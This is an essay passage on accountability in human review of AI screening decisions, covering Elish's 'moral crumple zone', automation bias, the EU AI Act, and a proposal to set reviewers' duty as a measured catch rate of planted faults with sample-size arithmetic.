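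The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame after an accident involving a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs an impact to protect the driver, but in Elish's version the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but operators thought it had closed because a light in the control room went out. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators. A reviewer is in a similar position when they assume an item is sound because the AI screen didn't flag it, since the screen may never have checked for the fault.

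The EU AI Act puts its oversight duties on the companies that supply and use a system, which partly answers Elish. It doesn't stop an employer from disciplining the person who signed, or a court from finding that person negligent. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that someone who ignores contrary evidence they could easily have consulted may be negligent, but that an error caused by an unreasonable workload can fall outside automation bias altogether. On that view, a reviewer with 2.2 minutes for a ten-minute check should not be blamed for a fault that only the full check would have revealed.

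### Writing the duty as measured performance

One reply to both critics is to require results instead of a person with certain qualities. A rule could require reviewers to catch a minimum share of planted faults that the screen has passed, without rejecting too many sound items. If they couldn't, the organisation would have to change the process or stop claiming that a person checks the work. Green's proposal is partly similar. Agencies would have to show evidence that any planned oversight works before they used an algorithm, and the public would have a say in whether to approve it. EU aviation rules already do something similar by requiring extra training for airport officers who find too few projected threats.

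Such a rule would be fair only if the test included enough planted faults. Suppose the law requires a catch rate above 50%, shown with 95% confidence. With 60 planted faults, a team would have to catch at least 37, and a team whose true catch rate is 60% would fail more than half the time. With 200 faults, it would have to catch 113, and the same team would pass about 86% of the time. A bank could run a test of that size, but a small employer with a few dozen decisions a year couldn't, so the law would have to let it use another kind of evidence.

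Measuring how many errors reviewers catch would address Green's first argument better than the second. A high catch rate would show that people can do the job they have been given, but not that a government should be using the algorithm for that purpose at all. Measurement would help with Elish's problem only if the organisation had to answer for the results. If the figures were used to rank individual reviewers, they would make it easier to blame the person who signed.
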